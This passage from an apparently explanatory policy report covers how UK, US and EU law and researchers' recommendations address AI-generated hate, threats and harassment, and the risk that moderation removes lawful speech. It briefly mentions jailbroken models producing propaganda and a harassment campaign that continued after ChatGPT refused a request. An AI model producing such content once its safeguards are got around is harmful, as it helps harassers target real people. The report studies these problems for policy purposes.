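The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, mainly binds search engines and "user-to-user services", where people can see what other users post. The UK government's *Voluntary guidance for internet infrastructure providers on preventing terrorism online* notes that the Act sets out those services' responsibilities for preventing terrorism and that Ofcom is the regulator. The Act also covers other illegal content, including threats, harassment and stirring up racial hatred. A platform has the same duties whether a user wrote an abusive post or generated it with a machine.

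Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act applies to a chatbot service if users can share the chatbot's output with one another on the service, or build chatbots that others can use. The customised ChatGPTs that Shen and colleagues found in OpenAI's store seem to fit the second description. The Act can also cover a chatbot that searches several websites, as a search service. But most duties in the Act as originally passed don't apply to a chatbot that only answers a single user in private and doesn't search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

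The Act also addresses floods directly. Once Ofcom has placed the largest services in the top category, they will have to offer adults a way to verify their identity and a way to filter out users who haven't. Verification is optional, so anonymous users can keep posting, but their targets can choose not to hear from them. This seems a better compromise than compulsory identification, although the filter would hide anonymous whistleblowers as well as bots.

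The Act made it an offence for users to send a message that threatens death or serious harm if they intend the recipient to fear that someone will carry out the threat, or are reckless about causing that fear. Older laws cover harassment and stirring up hatred.

### United States law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing speech merely because it is hateful. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court confirmed that the First Amendment has no general exception for speech that demeans people for their race, religion or similar characteristics. Most propaganda that a jailbroken model could produce is therefore lawful to publish, whether a person or a program wrote it.

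Federal law does make it a crime to send a threat across state lines, or to stalk someone online through a course of conduct that is intended to harass or intimidate them and causes them substantial emotional distress. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set aside the conviction of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, opening a new account each time she blocked him, because prosecutors had not shown that he understood how threatening the messages were. The Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the sender consciously ignored a substantial risk that the recipient would see the messages as threats.

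Automation complicates that test because someone who has a program send 1,000 messages may never have read most of them and could say that he didn't know what they contained. But if he asked the model for threats, or kept sending messages after the target begged him to stop, recklessness shouldn't be hard to prove, though finding him may be much harder.

The First Amendment restrains the government, so private platforms may remove lawful hate speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, but it is less clear that it covers text a company's own model writes. Neither law requires developers to make their models refuse to write lawful hate speech, and a statute that did would face a serious constitutional challenge.

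| Law | Model developer | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Bound only if it also runs a service the Act covers | Must handle reports and complaints; the largest must reduce wider risks | Can lose an account for repeated illegal posts |
| EU terrorist-content regulation | No duty as a developer | Must remove content within an hour of an order | No direct duty |
| EU AI Act | Must mark output and disclose chatbots; extra risk duties for the most capable models | Bound only if it provides or uses AI itself | Must label some public-interest text, but not for personal use |
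| UK Online Safety Act | Bound if users can share the chatbot's output or it acts as a search service | Must reduce illegal content | Commits a crime by sending serious threats |
| US federal law | No general duty to refuse hateful requests | No duty to remove lawful hate | Commits a crime by threatening or stalking |

### What ICCT and VOX-Pol recommend

Molas and Lopes want AI companies to ask for official identification or a payment card before opening an account. A banned user could then not return with just a new email address, and the police could trace people who broke the law. They observed far-right users worrying that someone could trace them, which gives the proposal some support. But those users could move to an open-weight model, and everyone else would have to give an AI company their identity along with a record of their questions.

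Molas and Lopes also want laws that require companies to forbid harmful content in their terms of service, so that users can't just switch to a laxer tool. They recommend more direct observation of extremist forums, which laboratory tests can't replace, and more information sharing between companies and governments.

Their most contentious proposal is legislation that would make platforms show less "borderline" content, which is hateful or extremist but probably lawful. A year later, in another ICCT report, van Ginkel and colleagues advised policymakers to stop using the word "borderline", because no law defines it and restrictions on speech are legitimate only when they have a basis in law.

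Van Ginkel and colleagues tried to build a more precise framework for the Dutch government. They wrote a codebook of signs of terrorist, illegal and implicitly extremist content, such as irony that conceals a hostile meaning, and tested it on posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. The coders disagreed about some signs, and interpreting many of them depended on knowing who was speaking and to whom. The researchers concluded that a universal and reliable framework isn't currently feasible. The pilot was small, but SoftHateBench found much the same difficulty with subtle hate on a larger scale.

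They recommend smaller improvements instead. Software would screen posts first, people would judge the difficult ones, and two reviewers would look at each borderline case. Platforms would publish clearer definitions, offer real appeals and use milder measures than removal. Governments would explain local events and coded expressions to companies that know little about a small language such as Dutch. All of this needs moderators, but platforms have been cutting them. The platforms declined to take part in the study.

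In a report with the Christchurch Call Foundation, VOX-Pol (2026) recommends that developers test models for the symbols and language of each kind of extremist, rather than use one-size-fits-all safety tests, because different extremists use the same tools differently. It also wants developers to publish the results, and it calls for regular channels through which AI companies and social media platforms warn each other, with contributions from outside researchers. These channels could build on two existing organizations. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, set up a group for sharing such warnings in early 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum brings together the leading AI developers.

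In the campaign against Takaichi, about two weeks passed between ChatGPT's refusal and the user's progress report. OpenAI could have used such a channel during that time to tell X, Pixiv and Blogspot what to look for. This raises the same privacy concerns as AI companies sharing customers' data with one another.

### The risk to lawful speech

A platform that faces penalties for leaving illegal posts online, but not for removing lawful ones, has a reason to remove too much. Let *q* be the chance that a reported post is illegal, *F* the expected cost to the platform of leaving an illegal post up, and *C* the cost of removing a lawful one. The platform saves money by removing the post when:

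**q × F > (1 − q) × C**

If *F* is $100 and *C* is 10 cents in lost advertising and goodwill, the platform should remove anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. It would remove up to 999 lawful posts to catch one illegal one. If users appeal one in ten wrongful removals and each appeal costs $5 to handle, *C* rises to 60 cents and the threshold to 0.6%, which is still very low. These figures are invented, and the Digital Services Act penalises failures to follow its procedures rather than every wrong decision, which weakens the incentive to remove too much. But the calculation shows why a right of appeal alone won't prevent excessive removal.

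van Ginkel and colleagues warn that cautious platforms remove legitimate criticism, satire and dissent, and that this falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. Detectors give one reason to believe them, since they can wrongly flag harmless text that names such a group or quotes abuse.

Harassers can also exploit a duty to act on complaints by filing false ones, as Chinese operators claimed to have done against Hui Bo. A language model could give each false complaint its own wording and a plausible legal argument. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but this rule is easier to enforce against one persistent complainant than against 500 fake accounts.

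Free expression can also be an argument for moderation. Many of the women in Posetti and colleagues' survey censored themselves to avoid abuse, and moderators would have no record of what they decided not to write. Platforms can also remove too little, as Twitter did in the sample from Tonneau and colleagues.

Rules about conduct avoid some of this conflict. A platform does not have to judge a person's opinions to stop him from using 40 accounts to contact somebody who has blocked him. A law against stalking can also apply to him whatever he believes. These rules do much less about a propagandist who posts subtle hate under his own name to people who have chosen to follow him.
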